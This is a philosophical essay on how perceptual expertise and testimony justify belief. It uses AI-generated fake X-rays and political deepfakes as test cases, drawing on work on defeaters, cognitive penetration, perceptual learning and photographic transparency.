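# When Looking Is No Longer Enough: Expert Perception, Testimony and AI-Generated Evidence

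## What does it take to be justified by looking, or by being told?

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, count perception and testimony among the main sources of both. Perception is the use of the senses. Philosophers use "testimony" broadly, to cover any spoken or written statement that a hearer takes as a reason to believe what the speaker says. Expert judgement often involves both. A radiologist, forensic examiner or art historian forms a belief by looking at something, and a patient, jury or buyer then takes the expert's word for it. AI systems can now produce images, recordings and documents that trained people often fail to tell from genuine ones, which creates a problem for the expert's perception and therefore for the testimony based on it.

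Suppose a radiologist opens an X-ray file from the hospital's archive and sees a fractured wrist. She tells the patient that his wrist is broken, and he believes her. Neither of them knows whether an X-ray machine recorded the image from his arm or somebody made it on a computer and put it in the archive.

In the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 news report *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, who led a study of fabricated X-rays, described two ways they could be misused. A claimant could support a fraudulent lawsuit with an X-ray of a fracture that never happened, or hackers could break into a hospital's network and insert false images into patients' records. *CT-GAN* (2019) had already described software that adds lung cancer to a three-dimensional CT scan or removes it. The three radiologists who read the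 altered scans nearly always gave the diagnosis the attacker wanted.

### Authenticity and content

The radiologist has to get two judgements right. An authenticity judgement is about whether an item (an image, a recording, a document) is genuine or fabricated. A content judgement is about what the item shows, in this case that the X-ray shows a fracture. Most of her training was in content judgements. On most working days she makes no authenticity judgement and assumes the file is labelled correctly.

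A radiologist can be right about whether an X-ray is genuine but wrong about what it shows, or the reverse. She might mistake a shadow for a break in a genuine X-ray, or accurately describe a fabricated one that she believes is real. *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography* tested these judgments separately. Five radiologists first judged whether each of 103 chest X-rays, 55 of them computer-made, was real or artificial. In separate tasks, they sorted real and computer-made images into four classes: fluid around the lung, enlarged heart, lung mass, or nothing found. A radiologist who answers "lung mass" for a computer-made image may well be correct about what the image shows, even though the lung it depicts doesn't exist.

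The patient cares about his wrist, and to draw a conclusion about it from the file, the radiologist must judge both that the image shows a fracture and that it is an image of him. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for clinical practice in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. They argue that a false health claim calls for a check on its accuracy and a manipulated scan for a check on the integrity of the evidence, and that passing one check is no substitute for passing the other. Perceptual verification is the attempt to settle either matter by looking or listening alone.

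### Justification, knowledge and defeat

A belief is justified when it has the right kind of support, but philosophers disagree about what kind that is. A belief about a nearby object seen in good light is clearly justified, and one that comes from wishful thinking is not. Justification is not enough for knowledge, since a justified belief can be false and nobody can know a falsehood. Truth is not enough either. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, gives the example of someone who believes, for no good reason, that the number of stars is even. If that belief happens to be true, the person still does not know it.

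For a long time, the standard definition of knowledge was justified true belief. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that this definition is too broad. Someone with good evidence that Jones owns a Ford may infer that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. If Jones has no Ford but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, the inferred belief is justified, but true only by luck. The same could happen with the X-ray if somebody planted a fabricated image of a broken wrist in the record and the patient's wrist happened to be broken in the same place. A radiologist who read the image carefully would have a true belief about the wrist, but few philosophers would say she knows it is broken.

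Justification for a belief is immediate when it does not depend on the justification of any other belief, and mediate when it does. The usual example of immediate justification is a person who sees a hand in front of her and believes there is a hand there. Pryor (2000) argues in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* that perception justifies beliefs in this way. On his view, when it perceptually seems to you that something is the case, you thereby have some justification for believing it, and you don't need a background belief about how well your eyes work or any reflection on your experience. Testimony can give mediate justification. Suppose Mark believes that his computer has a hardware fault because his wife told him that Peter said so, and he knows Peter to be an expert. His belief about the computer is only as well justified as his beliefs about who said what and about Peter.

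Pryor is explicit that other beliefs can take away immediate justification, even though having it requires no other belief. His examples are of hands and tables, and it is a further question whether a trained person sees a fracture on a screen in the same direct way or infers that it is there.

What takes justification away is a defeater. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* follows the philosopher John Pollock in separating two main sorts:

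- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false. Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and the owner then tells her that there are no sheep in it.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that one's evidence does not support the belief, without being a reason to think the belief false. A visitor to a factory sees red-looking widgets on the assembly line, and the superintendent then explains that red lamps are shining on them.

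Learning about the lighting undercuts the belief that the widgets are red, but they may still be red. Kelp illustrates this in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat* with a red-lit surface, where the viewer learns that looking cannot settle what colour the surface is. The widgets look as red as they did before, so the original ground for the belief remains, but, as McGrath says, it no longer supports the belief.

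In the hospital case, suppose the security staff tell the radiologist that an intruder replaced an unknown number of files overnight. She now has an undercutting defeater for her belief that the wrist is broken. Suppose they also tell her that this file is a fabrication. That rebuts her authenticity judgement, if she had made one. It only undercuts her belief about the wrist, which may be broken anyway, and it doesn't affect her content judgement, because the image still shows a fracture. Rebutting her belief about the wrist would take different evidence, such as a second X-ray, taken in front of her, that shows the bone intact.

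In the original case, nobody has told the radiologist anything. Some philosophers count only a person's own mental states as defeaters, such as the belief that red lamps are on. Others also count facts the person is unaware of. An unsuspected fabrication is a defeater only in the second sense. It can keep the radiologist from knowing that the wrist is broken, even though she is still quite reasonable to believe it.

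### Reliability or evidence

How reasonable she is depends on what makes a belief justified, and there are two leading answers. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the standard version to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman, who left the required share of true beliefs vague, though it must be well above half. Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified if it fits the person's evidence. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, give the example of someone who looks at a green lawn in broad daylight and is justified in believing that there is something green ahead because that belief fits the evidence. Both views count this belief as justified, but they disagree about cases in which everything seems normal and is not. Beddor points out that vision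 would be an unreliable process in a world full of mirages and optical illusions, so on a simple reliabilist view two people could have exactly the same experiences and only one of them be justified. Most evidentialists find that hard to accept, because the two have the same evidence.

Two radiologists with the same training look at the same image, one in an archive of genuine files and the other in an archive full of planted files that nobody suspects. A typical evidentialist will call them equally justified. A reliabilist will be inclined to say that the second has lost some justification without noticing. But this depends on how we describe the process that produced her belief. "Reading X-rays" is reliable across the world's hospitals, while "reading X-rays from this archive this week" is not, and simple reliabilism has no rule for choosing between the descriptions. Critics call this the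 generality problem, and it is one of the main objections to the view.

Evidentialism also has an awkward consequence. Feldman and Conee accept that a justified belief can result from irresponsible inquiry, since on their theory justification depends on how well a belief fits the evidence a person has, however she came by it. A radiologist who never asked where her files come from could be as justified as a careful colleague. On their view, one can criticize her conduct as careless without denying that her belief is justified.

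Evidentialists and reliabilists disagree most when nobody suspects anything. Once the radiologist hears of the intruder, an evidentialist can say that she has lost her old justification because her evidence has changed. A reliabilist can agree if he accepts the condition, added in Goldman's later work, that the believer has no defeater.

### Taking someone's word

The patient saw only grey shapes, if he looked at the image at all. His belief rests on what the radiologist told him. Hardly anyone denies that people learn this way. Gelfert (2018) observes in *Testimony* that the debate is mostly about how and when they do.

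Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs independent reasons to trust the speaker. In the precise version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if the hearer has positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, to think the testimony reliable, and has no undefeated defeater. Global reductionists require reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. Such reasons seem impossible to supply, since no one could check enough claims in fields such as history and medicine without relying on somebody else's word. Local reductionists require only reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion.

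Non-reductionists, who draw on Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says by default, unless there is an undefeated defeater. Reid thought testimony was like perception in this respect. He held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, with some sense of when not to.

The main charge against non-reductionists is gullibility. If trust needs no positive reason, a reader may believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website simply because the reader has no reason to doubt the post. Some non-reductionists reply that the hearer must also watch for defeaters. The main charge against reductionists is that they demand too much of the hearer. A three-year-old has no track record by which to assess her parents and surely learns from them anyway, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel seems entitled to believe the answer.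 Some critics also cite evidence from social psychology that people are poor at noticing when a particular statement is false, so few hearers could meet the reductionist standard. Hybrid views seek a middle position. One requires positive reasons of adults but not of small children. Another requires only fairly weak reasons of the hearer, provided the speaker is actually reliable.

The patient can probably satisfy a local reductionist about the fracture. Perhaps this radiologist's earlier findings were confirmed when he went for treatment. But this is evidence of her skill at reading scans, and it has little bearing on whether the file is genuine. The non-reductionist's default does not obviously help either, because it covers what a speaker says, and the radiologist assumed the file was genuine without saying so. The patient has inherited an assumption that nobody in the chain has vouched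 for. That assumption did little harm while fabricated X-rays were rare and hard to make.

### Generative models and the expert's advantage

Fakes are no longer hard to make. A generative model is an AI system that produces new images, sound, video or text resembling the material it was trained on. During training, software adjusts the model over many examples until its output has the patterns of the real thing. A user can then type a description and get a picture. A synthetic item is an image, recording or document that comes wholly or partly from such a model, and a deepfake is a synthetic item that passes for a genuine recording.

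Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used two general-purpose image models to make chest X-rays showing disease. In one condition, they gave the models only a text description of a patient's age, sex and findings, taken from a real radiology report. In the other, they added a normal X-ray from a different person of the same sex and similar age, and asked the models to add the disease to it. Four radiologists judged the results and failed to identify more than half of the synthetic images.

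In the words-only condition, no X-ray beam had to pass through anybody to make the picture. A camera or an X-ray machine needs something in front of it, but Carlson (2021) stresses in *Skepticism and the Digital Information Environment* that a deepfake need have no causal connection to its apparent subject. A digital image is a data file, and software can write one without recording any scene. The model did learn from real images, but those were of other people, so they give no information about the wrist or chest of the patient whose name is on the file. In the second condition, the picture was based on a real body, but it was someone else's and did not have the disease.

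Expert advantage is the amount by which an expert's judgement is better evidence than a novice's on the same question, so an expert's advantage can differ from one question to another. A radiologist's opinion is much better evidence than a patient's on whether an X-ray shows a fracture, but her advantage on whether the X-ray is genuine could be large, small or nil. Years of practice on genuine scans taught her to recognise fractures but gave her little opportunity to learn to tell genuine scans from fakes. A forger also has good reason to reproduce the features that an expert looks for. This raises the questions of when experts lose their advantage and whether they can regain it by relying on something other than appearance.

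## Does an expert see more than a novice, or only infer better?

An ornithologist points out a yellow warbler in a tree to a beginner. The beginner looks and sees a yellow bird, but he can believe it is a warbler only because she told him. Ransom's *Expert Knowledge by Perception* (2020) compares the pair to a radiologist who readily points out a tumour and a novice who sees only a shadowy patch.

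The ornithologist and the radiologist have what psychologists call perceptual expertise. They can recognise things of a certain kind reliably, automatically and extremely fast. Philosophers disagree about how this works. The expert may have the same visual experience as the novice and draw a better conclusion from it, or her experience may itself be different. If it is different, philosophers also dispute whether her knowledge or her practice changed it. The answer affects whether a radiologist's belief that there is a tumour on a scan can be immediately justified, as your belief that there is a hand in front of you may be, or whether its justification always depends on other beliefs.

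### Three accounts of a glance

On the inference account, both walkers see the same colours and shapes, but the ornithologist also knows that birds with this look are yellow warblers. She need not reason consciously to identify the bird. The philosopher Fred Dretske, whom Millar quotes at length in *The Scope of Perceptual Knowledge* (2000), gave the example of a woman who can tell silk from polyester by its greasy feel. Her mind doesn't pass from a premise to a conclusion, and Dretske thought it misleading to call this inference. But on his view she can know that the fabric is silk only if she knows the more basic fact of how it feels, so one belief still depends on another.

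The two other accounts hold that training changes the experience. On these accounts, the bird looks like a yellow warbler to the ornithologist in the same way that it looks yellow to both the ornithologist and the novice. Philosophers call this the rich content thesis because it allows experience to represent kinds of thing as well as colours, shapes, positions and movement.

One explanation of the change is cognitive permeation, which most authors call cognitive penetration, where a person's beliefs or other mental states, such as moods and desires, alter what she experiences. Siegel (2011), in *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*, suggests that an X-ray may look different to a radiologist because of her expertise, and that she then gets more information from looking at it than other people do. Dustin Stokes defends a strong version of this idea. He concludes that some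 perceptual expertise is "genuinely theory-laden perception" and an intellectual virtue (quoted in Vance, *Vicious Perceptual Expertise*).

The other explanation is perceptual learning, a lasting change in perception that comes from practice with many examples. In *Comments on Stokes*, Copenhaver contrasts this with permeation in Stokes's sense, which works from the top down, and any explanation of it must mention what the expert believes or knows. Copenhaver thinks at least some perceptual expertise is perceptual learning instead.

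Introspection is unlikely to settle the question, because on all three accounts the ornithologist looks at the tree and simply finds herself believing that there is a warbler in it.

### When a belief shapes what one sees

Many philosophers distrust permeation, and an example of Siegel's shows why. Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When she meets him, her belief makes his face look angry to her. She takes this look as further evidence and becomes surer that he is angry. Siegel compares this to a gossip circle in which Jill tells Jack something, and Jack forgets who told him and repeats it to her. Jill would be silly to treat his report as independent support. Similarly, she thinks she is checking her belief against the world when she looks at Jack's face, but his face looks angry to her because of that belief, so the look isn't independent support either.

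A trained observer's belief could also produce the experience that seems to confirm it. Some early users of microscopes believed that sperm cells contained embryos, and some of them claimed to see the embryos. Siegel asks us to imagine one whose belief really did produce the experience. It seems wrong that looking through the microscope should justify his unsupported hypothesis.

It is harder to say exactly what is wrong. Pryor, who holds that perceptual experience justifies beliefs immediately, had argued that how a person came to have an experience is a separate issue from what the experience justifies. Siegel grants that permeation need not make the justification mediate, but she objects that an experience with the wrong history may fail to support the belief at all. Chudnoff (2019), in *Experience and Epistemic Structure*, describes a later version of Siegel's view. In this version, Jill's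 unfounded fear causes her experience, and the experience then gives less support than normal, even though there is no defeater.

A radiologist who sees a tumour is usually in a better position than Jill, who would see anger whatever Jack's face was like. The radiologist's knowledge of tumours does not make her see one in every image. This difference matters to Lyons (2016), who favours a reliabilist view in *Inferentialism and Cognitive Penetration of Perception*, on which permeation is bad exactly when it makes a person less reliable. In one example, a rock looks like gold to two prospectors, to one because of his long experience and to the other because of wishful thinking. The wishful prospector would see gold in any yellowish rock. Lyons also describes a hiker who believes, for no good reason, that the woods are full of snakes. The belief primes him to spot camouflaged snakes his companion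 misses, and he makes no more false identifications than before. Lyons thinks the hiker's beliefs about the snakes he sees are perfectly well justified, although an unfounded belief helped to produce them.

Stokes also points out that experts outperform other people in their own field, which would be odd if permeation were always a defect. Vance objects to the further claim that such expertise is a virtue, because virtues are general, as honesty is, and skill with birds is narrow. This objection does not count against the experts' better performance.

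### Ransom's argument

Ransom agrees that experts see more but denies that permeation is the reason. Her argument has four steps.

1. Training enriches experience. A yellow warbler comes to look like a yellow warbler.
2. If background beliefs brought about this change, the expert's belief would be only mediately justified, because it would depend on the justification of those background beliefs.
3. Background beliefs did not bring it about. Perceptual learning did.
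4. Perceptual learning does not involve beliefs in a way that amounts to permeation.

Ransom concludes that the expert's belief is immediately justified. Learning can therefore add to the beliefs that perception alone can justify, which she calls the wider scope thesis.

She assumes the first step here and defends it in another paper. Philosophers who think experts make fast inferences from ordinary appearances will reject it, and the later steps give them no reason to change their minds.

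The second and third steps need a definition of permeation. Ransom gives three conditions that are jointly sufficient:

- *Causal:* the background belief is a cause of the experience.
- *Internal:* the belief feeds directly into perceptual processing. It does not merely lead the person to look somewhere else.
- *Semantic coherence:* the content of the belief has a meaningful, non-arbitrary connection with the content of the experience.

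Suppose you expect a friend at your office, so you watch the door and see her when she arrives. Your belief that she would come helped cause your experience of seeing her, and the content of the belief matches that of the experience. But this is not permeation, because the belief only redirected your attention.

It is hard to explain expertise by permeation because people can acquire beliefs quickly but become experts slowly. A beginner may firmly believe what an expert tells him about a warbler and still be unable to pick out the next one. Defenders of permeation therefore hold that beliefs change perception slowly. Ransom thinks they have left the mechanism vague, so she proposes one on their behalf, the belief-driven hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a novice first learns that robins have red breasts, brown feathers and a yellow ring on the beak. She then checks birds for these features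 one at a time. After much repetition, the checking becomes automatic. She attends to the features together, without effort or eye movements, and the bird looks like a robin.

Ransom uses a principle from Nicholas Silins to show that the resulting belief would be mediate. If an experience has a certain content partly because of a belief you hold, it justifies you in accepting that content only if you have justification for the belief. Silins's example is Alexa, who believes without good reason that things with a certain look are sheepdogs. Because of that belief, a dog looks like a sheepdog to her. It would be odd if she could now become justified in believing that it is a sheepdog just by looking.

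Lyons's hiker is a problem for this principle. His belief about the woods was as unfounded as Alexa's about dogs, but he seems justified. One might reply that Alexa's belief supplies her standard for what a sheepdog looks like, while the hiker's only makes him more alert to snakes he could already recognise. Ransom does not need this step in any case. If permeated experience can justify beliefs immediately, as Siegel allows, then the expert's belief may be immediately justified however she acquired her skill.

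The argument rests mainly on the claim that perceptual learning, not belief, changes what experts perceive. On Ransom's own account, the pattern-driven hypothesis, real regularities in the examples a learner meets reshape her perception. Psychologists describe two processes. In attentional weighting, the learner gradually attends more to features that help identify a category and less to irrelevant ones. Useful features include the eyes and face shape for barn owls, and the legs, colour and beak for blue herons. In stimulus imprinting, the perceptual system groups these features and registers their arrangement, since eyes, a nose and a mouth make a face only in a certain configuration. The learner can then detect the category in perception without input from her beliefs.

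Volunteers needed roughly nine hours of practice, spread over two weeks, to learn to sort "greebles", gremlin-like figures made in a laboratory. The amount of practice they needed fits Ransom's account, but she admits that it may also fit the belief-driven one, since checking for features could take just as long to become automatic.

An experiment with another set of invented objects, "ziggerins", gives stronger evidence. Participants practised judging how the objects were oriented. Afterwards they were better at telling the shapes apart, although small differences in shape were irrelevant to the task and nobody had told them to look for any. If people can acquire some expertise without any beliefs about the relevant features, then expertise does not always require such beliefs. But this is far from showing that they play no part in medicine, where students get years of explicit instruction.

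Stokes appeals to a study of bird recognition to show that mere exposure is not enough. Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg trained 21 novices. Ten learned to name species of owl and to label wading birds only as wading birds, and the other eleven did the reverse. Both groups did better with the species they had learned to name. Ransom replies that on one of the tests the novices also improved significantly, though less, with birds whose species they had never learned. Ransom also points out that the trainers gave them only names and feedback on their answers, with no description of what to look for. The belief that a bird is a blue heron contains almost nothing about how herons look, and a trainee who learned the wrong name could have learned to recognise herons just as well. This is a fair reading of the experiment, since the novices who got feedback learned more without being taught a theory.

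X-ray technicians are a harder case because they look at chest images all day, yet Manning and colleagues found that five experienced technicians were not significantly better than eight novices at finding small growths in the lung. After six months of training in reading chest images, the same five were as accurate as eight experienced radiologists. The training seems to have given them beliefs they had lacked. But Ransom suggests that they had previously been learning a different pattern. A technician's job is to produce a good image, so she attends to its sharpness, density and contrast, perhaps attending less to what a radiologist looks for. Ransom concedes that nobody has tested whether technicians are perceptual experts on image quality. The groups were also very small, and the training presumably included both facts and practice, so we can't use the result to decide between the two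 hypotheses.

For the remaining cases, in which a teacher states the rule outright, Ransom uses a thought experiment. A learner wrongly believes that monarch butterflies are a darker orange than viceroys, when a reliable difference is a black stripe across the viceroy's lower wings. If she looks at enough labelled examples and learns to tell them apart anyway, she learned from the pattern rather than from her belief. If she never learns, her belief has again produced no expertise. Ransom infers that a true belief would contribute just as little.

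This is the weakest part of the argument, because true beliefs could help a learner even if false ones don't. Ransom accepts in a note that a false belief could slow learning and a true one could speed it up, but she attributes this to where the learner directs effort, not to what the belief is about. The two are hard to separate when the belief is about where to look. She also knew of no experiment on false beliefs and perceptual expertise. Her case is strong against the claim that every expert needs background beliefs, but much weaker against the claim that radiologists in fact use them.

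If she is right, we have an extra reason to trust experts in many fields, because their testimony rests on perception, not on background theory. A radiologist with mistaken ideas about how tumours grow could still be immediately justified in believing that the scan shows a tumour.

### The red spots in the dead man's eyes

Mousist (2026), in *¿Ven lo mismo expertos y novatos?* ("Do experts and novices see the same thing?"), defends the opposite view of how expert perception arises, with the courts in mind. In the paper's example, neighbours find a man's body in a bedroom. They notice that he isn't moving, his skin is slightly bruised and the room is in disorder, and they wonder whether he fell, had a heart attack or was robbed. Two forensic doctors then arrive, and one points a portable lamp at the man's eyes and immediately notices petechiae, small red spots that often accompany death by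 asphyxiation. The doctors suspect strangulation because of the spots, the colour of the neck and the absence of injuries that would fit a fall.

Mousist holds that the doctors both knew more than the neighbours and had a different experience of the same body, because their earlier cognitive states shaped what stood out to them. She thinks seeing the spots was the starting point for an inference rather than an inference itself, and that the reasoning began when the doctors connected the spots with strangulation.

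Her example supports permeation less clearly than she suggests, because the doctor moved a lamp and so was looking at the eyes in a light that the neighbours never tried. Mousist also explains the difference by where experts fix their gaze and how they direct their attention without moving their eyes. Part of the disagreement is over what "permeation" means. Siegel considered a definition that would include such cases but, to keep her discussion simple, adopted a narrower one that holds attention constant. Ransom also excludes shifts of gaze, though she allows some shifts of attention made without moving the eyes. Mousist's list of cognitive states includes learned patterns and habits of attention, which Ransom would count as products of perceptual learning. Mousist cites Ransom for a description of what perceptual experts can do but does not address the argument against permeation.

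Mousist's more important claim is that expert perception is richer than a novice's but also more opaque to everyone else. A court can ask the doctor about the distance and the lighting, as it would any witness, and find out whether anybody could have seen petechiae in those conditions. But it can't check why the spots stood out to her or how she organised what she saw, and it would be unreasonable to expect the judge to see them as she did. Her reasoning from the spots to strangulation is easier to examine, because she has to put it into words and other experts can contest it, though it still starts from a perception the court can't inspect.

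This opacity can hide mistakes. Mousist cites the case of Brandon Mayfield, whom FBI fingerprint examiners wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid bombings. The Spanish police had determined that the print was not his, but the examiners stood by their match. Later investigations blamed confirmation bias, among other causes. The examiners had adjusted their reading of the print to fit the suspect, much as Jill did with Jack's face. Mousist recommends safeguards such as keeping case information from examiners and having someone else independently review their work. She doesn't want to eliminate permeation, because she thinks experts owe their skill to it.

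Opacity is as much of a problem on Ransom's account, and may be worse. If permeation explains expertise, a court can at least examine the theory the expert learned, but an expert who learned patterns from thousands of examples may have no theory to examine. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they did it, but researchers identified the cues by questioning them about particular incidents. Some of the cues had not appeared in nursing or medical research, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses can't have learned the unpublished cues from a textbook, which favours Ransom. The episode also suggests that careful questioning can make expert perception somewhat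 less opaque.

### What every account takes for granted

In all these cases, there are warblers in the forest, and most things that look like warblers are warblers. Otherwise, inference, permeation and perceptual learning would give the ornithologist no advantage.

As a student, Millar learned to tell some sixty varieties of potato apart by the look of their plants. King Edwards and Pentland Crown looked very different to people with the training, but by the time he wrote about it he could no longer tell them apart. He calls this ability a discriminative capacity, and in later work a recognitional ability. Someone who can recognise apples by sight responds to things that look like apples by believing that they are apples. Millar thinks Dretske was wrong to require a belief about the look as well, since someone could learn to recognise apples without having any concept of how apples look.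 His account therefore lies between the others, because he holds that only the thing's look is strictly visible but that the belief that it is an apple is not inferred from it.

For this to give knowledge, the look must be "(nearly enough) distinctive" of the kind, which for Millar means that most things with that look belong to the kind. A radiologist can recognise tumours that have a telltale look even if many other tumours lack it, but she could not do so if many things with that look were not tumours. Millar returned to the issue in *Perceptual Knowledge and Background Beliefs* (2014), where he asked how a tree's appearance can reveal that it is a birch, given that something else could look the same.

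Kahneman and Klein approach the same condition from psychology. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, and Klein had studied its successes among people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree and found that they mostly didn't. Both accept Herbert Simon's definition of skilled intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory, and they conclude that it can develop only under two conditions:

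- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, that is, stable relations between things a person can detect and what she is trying to judge.
- She must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice and feedback that is quick and unequivocal.

Burning buildings probably do give signs that they are about to collapse, so an experienced commander's hunch deserves some trust. Share prices give traders no comparable signs, because prices would already reflect them. Kahneman and Klein also borrow the idea of a "wicked" environment, in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. For example, an early twentieth-century physician was often right about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling their tongues, and since he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was infecting them.

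Professionals are more skilled at some of their tasks than at others. Auditors, for example, may be expert at judging accounts receivable but much worse at recognizing signs of fraud. Professionals also can't tell by introspection which of their intuitions to trust, because faulty intuitions feel the same as sound ones and high confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Experts are better at noticing when something fits no familiar pattern, which helps them detect clumsy forgeries but not good ones.

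### If someone breaks the link

Suppose a forger fills an archive with scans that appear to show a tumour but come from no patient. The accounts were not designed for this case, but they have different implications for it.

On the inference account, the radiologist sees the patch accurately but then relies on the generalisation that patches like this are usually tumours, which the forger has made false for this archive. A warning should help her immediately, since she can stop using the generalisation. Telling her about a flaw that the fakes share should also help immediately, as long as she can see it.

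If permeation is the right account, a good fake will go on looking like a tumour to the radiologist. Her experience still responds to what is in the image, unlike Jill's, but a forger can exploit her expectations. A fake that fits the patient's history may look more convincing to radiologists who read the history first, so they should catch fewer forgeries. Warning radiologists about forgeries could also do harm. If beliefs can change how things look, someone who suspects forgery everywhere may start to see signs of it in genuine scans, just as Jill saw anger. By Lyons's standard, the same permeation can be good in an archive of genuine scans and bad in a corrupted one, even if the radiologist hasn't changed.

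On Ransom's account, the radiologist's perception reflects the genuine scans she trained on, and a warning about fakes does not retrain it. The warning gives her a reason to stop trusting how the image looks (an undercutting defeater), but the tumour will look as real as ever. To see the difference, she would need practice with many labelled fakes, and the fakes would have to share a visible pattern that lasts long enough to learn. Her training may even have made fakes harder to spot, because attentional weighting reduces attention to whatever is irrelevant to diagnosis, and that may include traces of forgery. If so, X-ray technicians, who attend to sharpness and contrast, might spot fakes better than radiologists do. Comparing the two groups would be a useful test of Ransom's explanation of why technicians miss tumours.

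Millar's condition applies whichever account is correct. Imagine 100 scans with a certain look, 95 of them from patients who have a tumour. If the forger adds another 100 with the same look, fewer than half of the total come from such patients, and the look is no longer distinctive. The radiologist is as well trained as before, but in that archive she can no longer recognise a tumour by sight. A well-known puzzle about fake barns concerns how many fakes it takes to have this effect, and how close they must be.

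The other problem is feedback. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour may discover her mistake when the patient later becomes ill, but if she accepts a forged image, she will often hear nothing more about it and remain as confident in her eye as before. Kahneman and Klein's second condition then fails, and experience with the corrupted archive may teach her that its images are genuine. The forger can learn more easily because he knows which images he made and can find out which were accepted.

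## Is believing a recording more like seeing or more like being told?

An ornithologist looks at the bird itself, but a radiologist looks at an image of the patient, and a forensic examiner may have only a video file that somebody sent her. Philosophers disagree about what kind of evidence photographs, videos and sound recordings give. On one view, a recording extends the senses, as a telescope does, so a belief based on it is perceptual. On another, it is closer to a statement, so the belief depends on the honesty and competence of whoever made the recording.

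### Seeing through photographs

Walton (1984), in *Transparent Pictures*, defended the strongest form of the view that believing a recording is like seeing. He argued that photographs are transparent, so someone who looks at a photograph of a dead relative literally sees the relative. On his view, a camera lets us see things in the past, just as a telescope lets us see distant things.

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, illustrates the claim with Queen Victoria's dog Looty, whom Friedrich Keyl painted in 1861 and William Bambridge photographed in 1865. According to Walton, people who look at the photograph see the dog, while people who look at the painting see only a picture of her, shaped by Keyl's perceptions and artistic choices.

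Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, set out the grounds for this claim:

- The photograph depends on the scene. If Looty had been standing up, it would have looked different.
- The dependence does not run through anyone's beliefs. If Keyl had wrongly thought that Looty had a white paw, he might have painted one, but the camera would have recorded the paw as it was.
- Things that are easy to confuse in a photograph tend to be things that really are alike, as in ordinary sight.

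A careful painting can meet the first condition, so the second is the main difference between photographs and paintings. But the second condition alone can't be enough for seeing. In *Looking Again through Photographs*, Walton replies to Edwin Martin's objection that footprints and seismograph traces are produced just as mechanically, yet nobody sees an earthquake by looking at its trace.

Cohen and Meskin also reject transparency. They argue that you see an object only if the visual process carries information about where it is in relation to you. If you walk around with a photograph of your grandmother, her position relative to you changes but the image stays the same, whereas what you see in a mirror normally depends on where the object is in relation to you. Earlier critics had said that seeing an object requires a belief about where it is. Walton answered with the example of someone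 who sees a carnation by way of a long series of mirrors, with no idea which direction it is in. Cohen and Meskin therefore require only the information, not the belief, since a thermometer carries information about a room's temperature whether or not anyone believes it.

This is a good objection to the word "see", but it matters less when photographs are used as evidence. An X-ray doesn't show where the patient is now, and the radiologist doesn't need it to. She needs the image to depend on the state of the bone, not on what somebody thought about it. A fabricated X-ray lacks that dependence. Walton's conditions concern how a picture was made, so a viewer can't confirm that a picture meets them just by looking at it.

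### What the photographer thinks

Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that a statement gives us a reason to believe it because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth. Cavedon-Taylor, in *Deepfakes*, quotes Moran's contrast with photographs. A camera on a timer can photograph a park with no one operating the camera. If we learn that the photographer isn't presenting the picture as a true record of what happened in the park, it is still as good a document as before. But if a man who seemed to be telling us about the park turns out to be rehearsing lines from a play, his words give us no reason to believe anything about the park.

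The contrast holds only if the photographer's attitude cannot affect what the picture shows. Once he can alter an image as easily as a sentence, viewers have reason to doubt what it shows if he does not present it as a true record. Moran's point therefore applies to genuine photographs, and a viewer must already have one to rely on his point.

Cavedon-Taylor holds that photographs give perceptual knowledge and that handmade pictures give only testimonial knowledge. When we see something in a photograph, we believe it by default and hold back only if we have reason to distrust the photograph. This resembles Pryor's account of perception, but also the non-reductionist account of testimony. Cavedon-Taylor accepts that beliefs based on photographs and on testimony arise in a similar way, but he holds that believing what someone tells us requires more justification. Rini's experience with a painting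 by Leo von Klenze fits this view. The painting, of a temple at Agrigento, seemed wrong to her because she had been there, but she couldn't say why. A photograph settled the matter by showing that the view in the painting is impossible.

An experiment suggests that the default is easy to override. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, reports that Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to call Donald Trump an insulting name, and asked whether Obama had ever called him that. Of those who saw only a four-second clip of the insult, 14.9% said yes, just over half said no, and just over 35% didn't know. Cavedon-Taylor can reply that the viewers had defeaters, since most people would be surprised to hear Obama talk like that in public. Even so, the participants were plainly weighing the clip against what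 they already believed about him.

Cavedon-Taylor also suggests that the spread of deepfakes may be a defeater for beliefs based on recordings. He had earlier thought that if people lost trust in photographs because of digital manipulation, they would need positive reasons to think that a photograph came from a reliable process. Their knowledge would then rest on inference, he thought, but not on testimony. An examiner who infers that a picture is genuine from the lighting, the weather records and the make of camera isn't taking the photographer's word for it, though they may be relying on someone else's.

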